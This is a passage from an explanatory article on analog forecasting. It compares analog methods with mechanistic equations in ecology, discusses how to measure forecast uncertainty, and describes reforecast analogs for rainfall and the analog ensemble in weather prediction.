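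For larvae, the equations were more accurate than analog forecasts up to 12 weeks ahead. For pupae, analogs were better two weeks ahead and the equations were better at six to 12 weeks. The results for adults were mixed. The equations had an advantage they would lack in the field, because the experimenters had set two of the parameters themselves and so knew their values.

The most accurate forecasts came from combining the two methods. Take the equation for adults:

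A(t) = P(t−1) · exp(−c·A(t−1)) + A(t−1) · (1 − μ).

The first term is the number of pupae that escape being eaten, and the second is the number of adults that survive. To use this equation, a forecaster needs the number of pupae, which the full model calculates from two more equations with their own uncertain parameters. The hybrid replaces those two equations with an analog forecast of pupae, so the forecaster only has to estimate the starting number of adults.

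Over the first four to six weeks, a hybrid did better than either method alone for all three life stages, and later it was about as good as the full equations. But Lagergren and colleagues tried six hybrids, and the best one differed between larvae, pupae and adults. Choosing the best one after seeing the results makes hybrids look somewhat better than they would in a real forecast, where forecasters have to choose in advance.

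### What equations offer besides accuracy

Hartig and Dormann also noted that equations help scientists understand the system and may carry over to new conditions. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* adds an argument about reliability, using the same theta-logistic example. An ecologist who has fitted an equation can simulate new records from it and distrust the forecasts if those records don't look like the real one. If they do, they also show how large the forecast errors are likely to be, because the true outcome of each simulation is known. The paper advises ecologists to keep to equations until someone develops a comparable check for mechanism-free methods.

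Perretti and colleagues had pointed out that users can test analog forecasts against observations. Such a test gives an average error over past cases, so the paper's description of mechanism-free forecasts as having "unknown reliability" is too strong. But the average error doesn't show which of today's forecasts to trust, and a short record leaves few cases to test on. Checks on equations are also imperfect, because an equation can reproduce the past for the wrong reasons.

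More accurate forecasts also don't always lead to better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) simulated a fishery whose manager sets harvest quotas using one of two imperfect models. Managing by the model that forecast the stock clearly better led to fewer fish and lower economic value. The manager would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because stocks and harvests kept matching the predictions. A fishery agency should therefore not choose a method by its forecast scores alone.

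### Thousands of wild populations

Simulations and beetle colonies provide cleaner data than most ecologists have. For *Complexity is costly* (2014), Ward, Holmes and colleagues assembled 2,379 records of wild birds, mammals and fish, each with at least 25 consecutive observations. They hid the last five observations of each record and forecast them with 49 methods, including linear models that predict from recent values, smooth curves fitted through time, simplex projection, the S-map, neural networks and random forests. Three specialists in simplex projection and the S-map, including Deyle, helped implement and test those two methods.

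The score divides the size of each forecast error by the average change between consecutive observations in the earlier part of the record, so errors for a flock of millions and a colony of dozens can be compared. The baseline was persistence, which scores about 1 for forecasts one step ahead.

| Animals | Records | Simple linear models against persistence | Simplex projection against persistence |
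|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,322 | About equal | Worse |
| Mammals | 46 | About equal | Worse |
| Marine fish (young per adult) | 214 | About equal | Worse |
| Pink and sockeye salmon | 89 | Better | Better |

Across all the species, persistence was the most accurate method. Even estimating a trend made forecasts less accurate overall, because short, noisy records give poor trend estimates. The S-map and neural networks were among the least accurate methods overall. For birds, mammals and marine fish, forecasts of every kind got steadily worse from two to four years ahead.

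Pink and sockeye salmon have regular cycles that last an even number of years. For some salmon, forecasts two and four years ahead were as good as forecasts one year ahead, because the population had returned to the same part of its cycle. Simplex projection and random forests matched the best linear models on pink and sockeye but didn't clearly beat them, since a linear model can also represent a cycle that alternates from year to year. On salmon with weaker cycles, the two methods did worse than persistence.

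The contest included simple population equations, such as random growth around a constant rate and growth that slows as numbers rise. Both are among the linear models in the table when population is on a logarithmic scale. The contest did not include detailed models of age groups, food or predators, so its results don't show how analogs compare with such models.

Ward and colleagues also tested analog methods under hard conditions. After they set aside the last five observations of each record, the shortest records had 20 left, well below the 35 to 40 that ecologists usually recommend. They knew that combining records can improve forecasts, as Hsieh and colleagues had found for coastal fish, but they forecast each record from its own past alone because they wanted to compare individual methods. Their results are therefore strong evidence against using simplex projection on one short record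 of a bird or mammal, but weak evidence about how well it works with pooled data or several variables.

The method's best-known success with a real forecast also involved salmon. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that Sugihara's team predicted the 2014 run on Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method did. The team had found that sea surface temperature helps to predict the run, although the two have no simple correlation. One year is weak evidence, but the forecast used a second variable, which Ward and colleagues did not allow.

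Persistence is also hard to beat for whole communities. *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices* forecast the number of bird species at sites across North America. Most methods correctly identified which sites would have many species, but none reliably predicted how the number at a site would change. Simple baselines that assumed no change generally gave the best forecasts, and they did better than the methods ecologists use most for this purpose, which relate species to their environment.

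### Machine-learned forecasters

Some machine learning methods that also forecast without equations can beat analogs. *Attractor Ranked Radial Basis Function Network* compared a neural network with multiview embedding, the analog method that combines many sets of variables. The data came from simulations of a three-species food chain, three interacting species and flour beetles, with 10 percent noise. The network's one-step forecasts correlated more strongly with the outcomes in almost every case. Both methods improved as the record grew longer.

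More flexible methods do not always beat equations, however. *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (2026) compared equations with fixed parameters and equations whose parameters could change over time with two common machine-learning methods, a neural network for sequences and a set of decision trees that correct one another's errors. On an epidemic data set, the equations with changing parameters had average errors of about 10 percent, and those with fixed parameters had average errors of 12 to 15 percent, depending on the noise. The machine-learning methods did notably worse than the equations.

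On records from several monitoring stations, the equations with changing parameters had an average error of about 11 percent, compared with 6 to 27 percent for those with fixed parameters and 23 to 34 percent for the machine-learning methods. Letting parameters change partly answers the "true model" objection, because an equation can then adjust where its fixed form would be wrong. The comparison did not include analog forecasting, so it shows only that equations can still beat general-purpose machine-learning methods.

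Results also depend on the case being forecast. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026) used a detailed simulation of COVID-19 to generate many different outbreaks, then forecast hospital cases one and two weeks ahead with 14 models. Some models used equations for transmission, and others used only statistical patterns. Every model was the best on some occasions and the worst on others.

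Some ecologists use several methods at once. In their experiment with single-celled organisms, Limberger and colleagues forecast 253 abundance records with a linear model, two kinds of analog forecasting, a random forest and a neural network. They trained on 111 observations from each record, several times as many as the shortest records in the 2014 contest contained. They used several methods to make sure that their findings about species diversity did not depend on the choice of method.

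### When forecasts without equations win

The case for analogs is strongest at short lead times. Perretti and colleagues reported an advantage for short-term forecasts, and among the beetles analogs clearly beat the equations only for pupae two weeks ahead. Equations lose their advantage at long lead times if the system is chaotic, but the long-term average then forecasts better than analogs do.

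The system also has to return often to similar states, which usually requires few effective degrees of freedom. Ecologists can check for this before they choose a method. Pennekamp et al. (2019) used permutation entropy, which measures how irregular the order of successive values is. Three values can come in six orders, from steadily rising to steadily falling. Random noise produces all six about equally often, while a regular cycle repeats a few of them. In simulations and in 461 real ecological records, permutation entropy correlated with forecast error. If a record's errors are much larger than expected from its entropy, the data may be poor or the record may need a different method.

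The amount of data needed depends on the system. Fifty counts were enough for simulations with one or a few interacting variables, but 20 were too few for most wild birds and mammals. Pooling data from similar populations can partly compensate for having too few counts.

The last condition is doubt about the equations. If ecologists have tested them as thoroughly as the flour beetle equations, fitting them with a method that can handle chaos is likely to forecast better than analogs, and replacing only the least certain equation with analogs may do better still. If nobody trusts the equations and the record is long enough, analogs are a reasonable first choice. If nobody trusts the equations and the record is short, Ward and colleagues' results support using the last count as the forecast.

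## Why did the method give no measure of its own uncertainty?

Analog forecasting produces an average but doesn't estimate how far that average might be from the truth, because the method makes no assumption about errors. In a regression, by contrast, the forecaster assumes that each outcome is a value on a line plus a random error. The forecaster can then use past cases to estimate how large those errors usually are and calculate an interval around each new forecast.

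McDermott and Wikle supplied the missing assumption for analogs by adding a term to the usual formula:

outcome = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ + ε,

where ε is a random error that follows a bell curve. They estimated the width of the curve from data as part of a Bayesian statistical model. The traditional formula has no ε. In the worked example it gives 5.67 for the outcomes 5.2, 5.7 and 6.1, and it would also give 5.67 for the outcomes 2, 5 and 10.

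### What can make the forecast wrong

Suppose that a state x leads on average to the outcome f(x), and that each actual outcome differs from that average by a random amount, the noise. The forecaster does not know f. An analog forecast then misses by

error = mismatch error + averaged past noise − new noise.

The mismatch error is the average of f over the analogs minus f(x). The averaged past noise is the average of the noise in the k past outcomes, and the new noise is the noise in the outcome being forecast. If the noise is independent from case to case with variance σ², and all the analogs count equally, the two noise terms have a combined variance of σ²(1 + 1/k). With three analogs, that is a third more than σ², the error variance if f were known exactly.

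For small mismatches, the theory of Platzer and colleagues gives

mismatch error ≈ G × (average of the analogs − present state),

where G is the factor by which the system multiplies a small difference in the starting state by the time of the outcome. They also show that a regression from the analogs to their outcomes can estimate G. In the worked example, the past values 5.1, 4.8 and 5.3 led to 5.7, 6.1 and 5.2, so higher values led to lower outcomes, and a straight line through the three cases has a slope of −1.76. The past values average 5.07, which is 0.07 above today's 5.0. The mismatch therefore makes the forecast about 0.12 too low. In a chaotic system, G usually grows with lead time.

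Measurement error has a similar effect. If today's true value were 5.2 and the instrument read 5.0, the forecaster would choose the same three analogs, but the true outcome would be about 0.35 lower than if the true value were 5.0. A change in the system's rules since the earlier cases, such as a warmer climate, shifts all the outcomes by roughly the same amount.

The forecaster's own choices add to the uncertainty. In the worked example, different choices of k, weights and method gave forecasts from 5.6 to 5.9, and the regression gave 5.78. The choice of embedding can matter much more. In the earlier fish-count example, adding the previous year's count raised the forecast from 5 to 7.8. In the rEDM package's tutorial, which uses a simulated chaotic series, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.85 with one value in the embedding vector, 0.96 with two and 0.58 with ten.

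The table lists the sources of error and shows whether each one appears in the spread of the analogs' outcomes and in the average error of past test forecasts, the two numbers forecasters can easily compute.

| Source of error | Effect on the forecast | In the spread? | In the average past error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect match | Shifts the average by G × mismatch | Partly | Yes, averaged over all states |
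| Growth of differences | Makes G larger | Yes | Yes, averaged over all states |
| Noise in the outcomes | Adds σ²(1 + 1/k) to the variance | Yes, the σ² part | Yes |
| Error in today's measurement | Leads to the wrong analogs | No | Yes |
| Few analogs | Leaves noise in the average | No | Yes |
| Changed rules | Shifts all outcomes alike | No | Only if the tests cover the change |
| Choice of k, distance and embedding | Changes which outcomes count | No | Only for the settings chosen |

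### An interval for the worked example

The outcomes 5.2, 5.7 and 6.1 have a mean of 5.67 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Dividing the standard deviation by √3 gives the standard error of the mean, 0.26, which measures how precisely three outcomes estimate the average of everything that might follow such states. The forecast is for a single outcome, which varies around that average as much as the past ones did, so reporting it as 5.67 ± 0.26 would understate its uncertainty. With 300 analogs and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.026, but the next outcome would still typically differ from the average by 0.45.

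In the ideal case, the true outcome is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the other three. The typical miss is then 0.45 × √(1 + 1/3) = 0.52, twice the standard error of 0.26. If the distribution is a bell curve, the true outcome falls within 0.26 of the forecast only a third of the time and within 0.45 52 percent of the time.

The range from the lowest outcome to the highest is easier to interpret, because its reliability does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The new outcome and the three old ones make four draws, and the new one is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth. It falls outside the range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so the range from 5.2 to 6.1 contains it half the time. In general,

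chance that the range of k outcomes contains the next one = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

The range of the analogs' outcomes should contain the true outcome 78 percent of the time with eight analogs and 96 percent with 50. Reaching 95 percent takes 39 analogs. An ecologist who uses E + 1 neighbors, where E is the number of values in the embedding vector, would need an E of 38, but few ecological records support more than about seven.

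With three outcomes, a 95 percent interval requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Assuming a bell curve gives 5.67 ± 2.24, or roughly 3.4 to 7.9. The interval is this wide because three values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Under the same assumption, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.23 to 2.8.

These figures are the best case, because in practice the analogs start from slightly different states than the present one, so the true outcome is not quite another draw from their distribution. The same condition applies to ensembles from weather models. According to *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), an ensemble's spread matches the typical error of its average, after a correction for the number of members, if the real outcome is statistically interchangeable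 with the members.

### What the spread of the analogs measures

The outcomes of analogs differ partly because the analogs started from different states. Platzer and colleagues calculated this effect for a system without noise. To a first approximation,

spread of outcomes ≈ |G| × spread of analogs.

In the worked example, the past values have a standard deviation of 0.25, and 1.76 × 0.25 = 0.44, which is almost all of the observed 0.45. Nearly all the spread among the three outcomes therefore comes from their different starting values.

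Spread is useful because G also appears in the formula for the mismatch error. Where small differences grow quickly, the analogs' outcomes differ more and the forecast is likely to miss by more. A forecaster can therefore use the spread to judge which of today's forecasts to trust.

The spread is a less reliable guide to the size of the error. The error depends on how far the present state is from the average of the analogs, while the spread depends on how far the analogs are from one another. If the analogs surround the present state, their differences from it partly cancel, and the spread is larger than the error. If the analogs all lie on one side, the error can be larger than the spread. Platzer and colleagues assume in their calculation that the present state is within about one standard deviation of the analogs' average. The worked example meets this condition, with a distance of 0.07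 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

Four forecasts printed in the rEDM tutorial show the difference between ranking errors and measuring their size. They come from the simulated chaotic series, which has no noise. The software calculates a variance for each forecast from the neighbors' outcomes, and the table gives the square root of that variance.

| Forecast | Outcome | Size of the miss | Spread |
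|---|---|---|---|
| 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| −0.021 | −0.034 | 0.013 | 0.075 |
| −0.666 | −0.769 | 0.103 | 0.258 |

The spread ranks the four forecast errors correctly, but it is two and a half to six times too large. Four cases are weak evidence, though they are consistent with the theory for analogs that surround the present state.

The same analogs can produce very different spreads, depending on how the forecaster uses them. In the worked example, averaging the outcomes gives a spread of 0.45. Averaging the changes gives 0.70, because a change is the outcome minus the starting value, so the factor G becomes G − 1, here −2.76. Platzer and colleagues found that averaging the changes gives a smaller spread than averaging the outcomes at very short lead times, when G is close to 1, and a larger one at long lead times. The regression removes the effect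 of the starting values and leaves a spread of only 0.08, but a line fitted to three points leaves small residuals, so this is much too small to use as an error estimate.

The variance that rEDM reports for an S-map forecast needs similar care. In the tutorial's example with Lorenz's 1996 model, two forecasts were off by about 0.1, while the reported variances correspond to a spread of about 3. The variance apparently measures how widely past outcomes scatter around the forecast before the regression adjusts for their different starting states. Treating it as the variance of the forecast error would overestimate the error about thirtyfold here.

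None of these spreads include errors that all the analogs share. If a change in climate had raised every outcome by 1.0 since the library was recorded, the three outcomes should be 6.2, 6.7 and 7.1. The forecast would be 1.0 too low, but the standard deviation would still be 0.45. Ensembles of river-flow forecasts have the same weakness. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) notes that errors in the observations, and variability common to all members, add to the forecast error without adding to the spread. The study therefore tests separately whether the spread has the right size and whether it ranks the forecasts correctly by their errors.

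### Differences too small for the library to record

Noise also makes outcomes differ. Two identical weather maps can develop differently because air motions too small for the map to show were different. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, measured how well the spread of analogs represents this kind of uncertainty. They used a version of Lorenz's 1963 model in which random disturbances stand for the small motions, so they could control the disturbances and the starting states separately. For each starting state they compared three ensembles of 50 forecasts:

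- The analog ensemble consisted of the outcomes of the 50 closest past states, which had different starting points and different disturbances.
- The ideal ensemble consisted of 50 runs from the exact starting state, each with its own disturbances. Its spread is what a forecaster who cannot observe the small motions ought to report.
- The mismatch ensemble started from the analogs' positions, but every run had the same disturbances as the true trajectory.

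At short lead times, the analog ensemble's spread was too wide because the analogs already differed at the start, while the ideal ensemble had no initial spread. The effect of the disturbances grew with lead time, and the two spreads converged. By Platzer and Chapron's rough conversion of the model's time units to weather time, the excess became negligible after about four days. It was larger for starting states in sparsely visited parts of the attractor, where the nearest analogs are farther away.

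Estimating the ideal ensemble's average from analogs took far fewer past states than estimating its spread. Platzer and Chapron varied the library from 700 to 700,000 independent states and used statistical tests to find the size at which they could no longer tell the analog ensemble from the ideal one. For the average, about 1,000 states were enough even at the most demanding lead time, a little over a day. The spread at that lead time took about 6,000. They assume that a search limited to a four-month season gains about 60 independent weather patterns a year, so collecting 6,000 would take 100 years.

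Real weather would probably need a far larger library. The model has only three variables, while the studies that Platzer and Chapron cite estimate the dimension of large-scale atmospheric circulation at 10 to 20. In that many dimensions, enlarging the library improves the matches very slowly. The tests were also lenient, because groups of 50 forecasts are too small to reliably reveal a difference in spread of 10 or 20 percent.

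Using fewer analogs would hardly reduce the excess spread, because in many dimensions the closest analogs are nearly as far away as the others. In 15 dimensions, cutting the number of analogs from 50 to five brings the farthest one only 14 percent closer. Platzer and Chapron recommend leave-one-out testing, in which the forecaster predicts each past state from the rest of the library and learns from the errors.

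### Did analog forecasters have no measure at all?

McDermott and Wikle claimed to know of no earlier method like theirs, but the claim covers only methods that use embedding vectors and measure uncertainty with a probability model. It leaves out meteorologists who match single maps and forecasters who report the spread of the outcomes, so it doesn't imply that analog forecasting had no measure of uncertainty. McDermott and colleagues later wrote more broadly that analog and other mechanism-free methods had traditionally lacked "a formal probabilistic error structure". They cited Tippett and DelSole as an exception, presumably because a constructed analog is a regression, for which statisticians have standard formulas for intervals.

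It would be false to say without qualification that the method gave no measure of its own uncertainty. In his 1989 forecasts for West Virginia, van den Dool found that the spread of the analogs' outcomes was an excellent predictor of a forecast's accuracy. He also suggested probability forecasts, since there were usually several good analogs. Other meteorologists later developed the analog ensemble, which routinely produces such forecasts.

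Ecologists also had a measure of spread available. *Package {rEDM}* (Park, Sugihara and Deyle, 2026), the software's manual, lists a variance as one of the outputs of every simplex projection. The introduction to an older version of *rEDM* used this variance to draw a band one standard deviation either side of forecasts of yearly sunspot numbers. Readers usually expect such a band to contain 68 percent of outcomes. But those forecasts used only four neighbors, so the band would contain about 56 percent at best, even if the neighbors' outcomes followed a bell curve and the true outcome were one more draw from it.

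Some comparisons of forecasting methods also give prediction intervals for analog forecasts. In *Using neural ordinary differential equations to predict complex ecological dynamics* (2023), empirical dynamic modeling and a type of neural network had the narrowest intervals of all the methods. Narrow intervals are an advantage only if they contain the true outcome as often as they should, and both methods tended to overestimate some of the populations.

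Most ecologists instead reported the average accuracy of their past forecasts, and this is still common. For example, *System Level Analysis and Management of Orbital Debris Using Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (2026) evaluates simplex forecasts by their correlation with the observations and their root-mean-square error, and chooses the embedding with the best scores. If researchers use the same test cases to choose the settings and to calculate the published error, the error will look smaller than it would on new data.

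An average past error is a measure of uncertainty, and forecasters can turn past errors into an interval without a probability model. If a forecaster has 19 past test errors, and the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, the next error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20. The forecast plus or minus the largest past error therefore contains the outcome 95 percent of the time.

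The drawback is that the interval has the same width for every forecast. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* similarly notes that statistical forecasts in general treat the unpredictable part of the weather as equally large every time, whereas an ensemble from a physical model can estimate it separately for each forecast. In the rEDM example, the root-mean-square error over the whole test was 0.23, which is about right for a forecast with a spread of 0.258 but far too large for one with a spread of 0.025.

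### When a decision depends on the measure

The spread summarizes k outcomes, and the average past error summarizes a set of tests. Neither is based on a model, so to calculate the probability of a particular event from either number, the forecaster has to assume how errors arise and how they are distributed.

Suppose the number in the worked example is a river's height in meters, and a warehouse floods when the river reaches 7 meters. Moving the stock costs $1,000, and a flood would destroy stock worth $50,000. Moving the stock saves money on average if the chance of a flood is above 1,000/50,000, or 2 percent. The table shows the answers from three ways of using the same forecast of 5.67 meters, assuming past test forecasts had a typical error of 0.5 meters.

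| How the owner estimates the chance | Chance of 7 or higher | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the three past outcomes as the only possibilities | 0 | Leave the stock |
| Uses a bell curve with the typical past error | 0.4 percent | Leave the stock |
| Uses a bell curve estimated from the three outcomes, allowing for how few they are | 6 percent | Move the stock |

The 0.4 percent estimate is reasonable if the river is in an ordinary state and the tests covered many similar states, while the 6 percent estimate is reasonable if nothing is known beyond the three outcomes. None of the three estimates accounts for a changed climate, an error in today's reading or the choice of three analogs instead of ten. A probability model would also need assumptions, but they would be explicit, and the owner could check the model's probabilities against what happened on other occasions.

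The choice of measure matters less when the cost depends only on the average outcome, which is roughly true for a company that sells power every day and can absorb small errors. It also matters less if the forecaster has hundreds of test cases from similar conditions and can count how often the river exceeded the forecast by more than 1.33 meters.

The lack of an uncertainty measure matters most when records are short and extremes are costly. McDermott and Wikle wanted to forecast soil moisture in Iowa up to six months before corn planting, so that farmers could plan irrigation and planting dates. They had less than a hundred years of data, and the number of neighbors and the length of the embedding could change the forecast substantially. Forecasters using earlier methods calculated each forecast as if their chosen settings were certainly right.

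## Can the outcomes of past matches serve as a probability forecast?

The simplest way to turn analogs into a probability is to count. If the river rose above 7 meters after four of the 50 past states most like the present one, the forecast chance of a flood is 4/50, or 8 percent. For k analogs and a threshold T,

P(outcome > T) ≈ (number of outcomes above T) / k.

Counting the outcomes treats them as a random sample from the predictive distribution. Like using their range, it requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, only that the coming outcome is another draw from it.

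In 1983 Kruizinga and Murphy used an analog procedure to produce probability forecasts of temperature in the Netherlands. Six years later Van den Dool found that the spread of the outcomes predicts a forecast's accuracy, which suggested that a sample of past outcomes also shows which days are harder to forecast.

A later Dutch scheme combined analogs with numerical weather prediction. It searched the previous 50 years for patterns similar to the computer's forecast of the flow about 5.5 kilometers up, over much of western Europe and the Atlantic. It then used the temperatures at De Bilt on those dates in a statistical forecast. These temperatures show what weather usually accompanies a given flow, but not how often the computer's forecast of the flow is wrong. If a one-day forecast and a ten-day forecast predicted the same map, they would have the same analogs, although the ten-day forecast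 is much more likely to be wrong.

### Matching forecasts with past forecasts

The modern form of the method finds past forecasts from the same computer model that resemble the current one, then looks up the weather that followed each. Suppose the model predicts 20 millimeters of rain. If only 5 to 15 millimeters fell most times it predicted about 20, the outcomes show that the model predicts too much rain and how much its errors vary.

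This requires a long archive of forecasts from one unchanged model, which weather services don't normally have because they keep improving their models. NOAA researchers therefore took a 1998 version of the US global model and ran it for every day from 1979 onward, 15 times a day from slightly different starting conditions. Meteorologists call such forecasts of past dates reforecasts. Hamill and Whitaker (2006), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, used 25 years of them to forecast daily rainfall across the contiguous United States. Their basic method works as follows:

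1. Average the 15 rainfall forecasts at each of 16 grid points, about 250 kilometers apart, around the area of interest.
2. Compare this pattern with the same average for past forecasts with the same lead time, from within 45 days of the same calendar date.
3. Keep the dates with the smallest root-mean-square difference.
4. Look up the rain that fell on those dates, on a grid with points 32 kilometers apart.
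5. At each point, use the share of dates with more rain than the threshold as the probability.
6. Repeat the search for the neighboring areas and join the results into a national map.

If three of four analog dates had more than 10 millimeters of rain at a location, the forecast probability of more than 10 millimeters there is 75 percent. Hamill and Whitaker used between 10 and 75 analogs. Fewer analogs worked better for heavy rain and for short lead times.

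Searching each region separately removes the need to match the whole atmosphere, because the weather forecast for Oregon has little bearing on tomorrow's rain in Washington, D.C. Each search covered 2,184 dates, with 91 eligible days in each of 24 other years. By van den Dool's formula, if the chance of agreement in each degree of freedom is one in ten, 2,184 independent dates have an 89 percent chance of containing a match in three degrees of freedom and practically no chance of containing a match in ten degrees of freedom. A smooth rainfall pattern over a single region has few degrees of freedom, and Hamill and Whitaker usually found many close analogs.

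Matching forecasts also makes an imperfect match less harmful, because the model starts from today's observations and the analogs are needed only to estimate how its forecasts tend to go wrong. Hamill and Whitaker point out that with an unlimited archive and a stable climate, the method could do no worse than climatology. If the model's forecasts had no relation to the weather, the analog dates would be a random sample of past days. As the model improved, the outcomes on those dates would cluster more tightly around the truth.

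### How well the rainfall forecasts did

To score a probability for a yes-or-no event, forecasters use the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 40 percent forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry, and lower is better. The Brier skill score compares this average with that of a forecast that always gives the long-term frequency for the place and season, so 0 again means no better than climatology.

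The table gives the Brier skill scores for forecasts of more than 2.5 and more than 25 millimeters of rain in a day, at lead times of one, three and six days. The raw ensemble's probability is the share of the 15 computer forecasts that exceed the threshold.

| Method | 2.5 mm, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 | 25 mm, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.26 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
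| Raw ensemble, amounts corrected | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Basic analogs | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Improved analogs | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Six-day analog forecasts of light rain were as skillful as one-day forecasts from the raw ensemble. But the raw ensemble is a weak baseline because it came from an old model with a coarse grid. In *New Experimental PQPF products from CDC*, Whitaker, Hamill and Wei compared the reforecast analogs with the ensemble US forecasters were then using. In some cases the analogs gained two to three days of lead time.

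The second row of the table shows why it was not enough to replace each forecast amount with the observed amount that is equally rare. In northern Mississippi in August, heavy rain was more common in reality than in the model, so this correction raised a 30-millimeter forecast to about 45 millimeters. But the heavy rain mostly fell on days when the model hadn't predicted it. When the model predicted about 25 millimeters, less than that fell on average, so the correction moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Analog forecasts avoid this mistake because they are based on what happened on the days with similar forecasts.

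Logistic regression did about as well as the analogs. It fits an S-shaped curve to all 2,184 past cases to estimate the probability of exceeding a threshold from the forecast rainfall and the moisture in the air. Since the two methods performed similarly, most of the gain evidently came from the long archive, and analogs were one good way of using it. Analogs are more convenient in that one set of chosen dates gives a probability for any threshold, whereas logistic regression needs a new curve for each. If the forecaster has matched several variables, the same dates also show how often cold, wind and rain occurred together.

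Two features of the test make the scores look better than they might in daily use. Forecasts for early years used matches from later years, which a real forecaster couldn't do, although Hamill and Whitaker found that the climate had not changed enough to invalidate the test. The usual way of averaging the Brier skill score also gives more weight to wet places. For heavy rain one day ahead in winter, the average was about 0.27, but far less than half of the map scored that high.

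### Checking and improving the probabilities

A reliability diagram checks calibration by grouping forecasts according to their probability and plotting how often the event happened in each group. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

At short lead times, rain came more often than the basic analog method predicted, so the points lay above the diagonal. Light rain is much more common than heavy rain, so a search for the forecasts closest to 20 millimeters finds more forecasts of 18 millimeters than of 22, and the outcomes are too dry. Hamill and Whitaker corrected this by comparing ranks instead of amounts. If today's forecast is the 50th wettest in the archive, the closest matches are the 49th and 51st, so wetter and drier cases appear about equally often. This made the probabilities for light rain much more reliable and raised skill one day ahead from 0.40 to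 0.42.

Other changes to the matching had smaller or mixed effects:

- Adding temperature and wind to the comparison lowered skill one day ahead from 0.40 to 0.38, because it gave less weight to rainfall.
- Matching each of the 15 forecasts separately, instead of their average, lowered skill at six days from 0.09 to 0.07. The average filters out details that the model can't predict so far ahead.
- Matching only the four central grid points improved forecasts of heavy rain one day ahead but made longer-range forecasts worse. In summer, the point where rainfall best followed the forecast lay on average about 155 kilometers from the forecast point at one day and 275 kilometers at five. A longer-range search therefore has to look at a wider area.

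Searching area by area also left visible seams in the map, because neighboring areas could have quite different analog dates. Hamill and Whitaker blended the probabilities from overlapping searches, and combining this with matching by rank gave the best scores for light rain.

Blending repairs a map of probabilities but doesn't produce realistic individual weather maps. If the third analog for one town is a wet day in 1987 and the third analog for the next town is a dry day in 1995, combining them can give weather that could not have happened. *Improving ensemble extreme precipitation forecasts using generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a common remedy, ensemble copula coupling, which keeps the analog values but arranges them across the map using the pattern in 31 forecasts from a physical model. At each location, the method assigns the wettest analog outcome to the forecast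 that is wettest there, the second wettest to the second wettest, and so on. The study used this combination as the baseline for testing a generative neural network.

### The analog ensemble

Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, carried the local search to its limit by searching separately for every weather station and lead time. Their method needs one current computer forecast instead of 15 or 20, because all the variety comes from past observations. The distance between the current forecast F for time t and a past forecast A for time t′ is

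distance = Σᵢ (wᵢ / σᵢ) · √( Σⱼ (Fᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ − Aᵢ,ₜ′₊ⱼ)² ).

The index i runs over the variables, such as wind speed and temperature. The weight wᵢ sets how much each variable counts, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its past forecasts, which puts variables with different units on one scale. The index j runs over a short window of times around the target.

Suppose the current forecast is for a wind of 8 meters per second and a temperature of 12°C, with standard deviations of 2 meters per second and 5°C and equal weights of 1. Comparing a single time, a past forecast of 9 meters per second and 17°C is at a distance of 1/2 + 5/5 = 1.5. A past forecast of 10 meters per second and 13°C is a closer match, at 2/2 + 1/5 = 1.2. Including the times just before and after distinguishes a rising wind from a falling one, much as an embedding vector does for a fish population.

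Delle Monache and colleagues used a Canadian global model and an archive of only 12 to 15 months. They forecast wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 stations across the contiguous United States, from late April through July 2011. Each forecast consisted of the 21 observations that had followed the closest past forecasts. They compared these forecasts with a statistically corrected 21-member ensemble from a Canadian regional model, and with logistic regression applied to the same single forecast.

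Forecasters often check a 21-member ensemble with a rank histogram. They sort the 21 values and record whether the observation falls below them all, between two of them or above them all, which gives 22 possible positions. If the observation is one more draw from the same distribution, each position should receive about 4.5 percent of the cases. Too many observations at both ends mean the ensemble is too narrow, and too many at one end mean it is biased. A flat histogram does not prove skill, because 21 days drawn at random from the same season would also produce one.

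A second check compares spread with error, because an ensemble whose spread never changed could not show which days are harder to predict. Forecasters group cases by spread and compute the error of the ensemble average in each group. In a calibrated ensemble of 21, the typical error should be about 2 percent larger than the spread, since the average of 21 values is itself slightly uncertain.

The analog ensemble was reliable, and its spread tracked how errors changed with the weather. Its skill matched or exceeded that of both competing methods. This large, independent test supports van den Dool's observation about spread, though it covered only about 100 days in a single spring and summer. The advantage in computation is clearer, because the competing ensemble requires 21 runs of a physical model for every forecast.

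### How long the archive has to be

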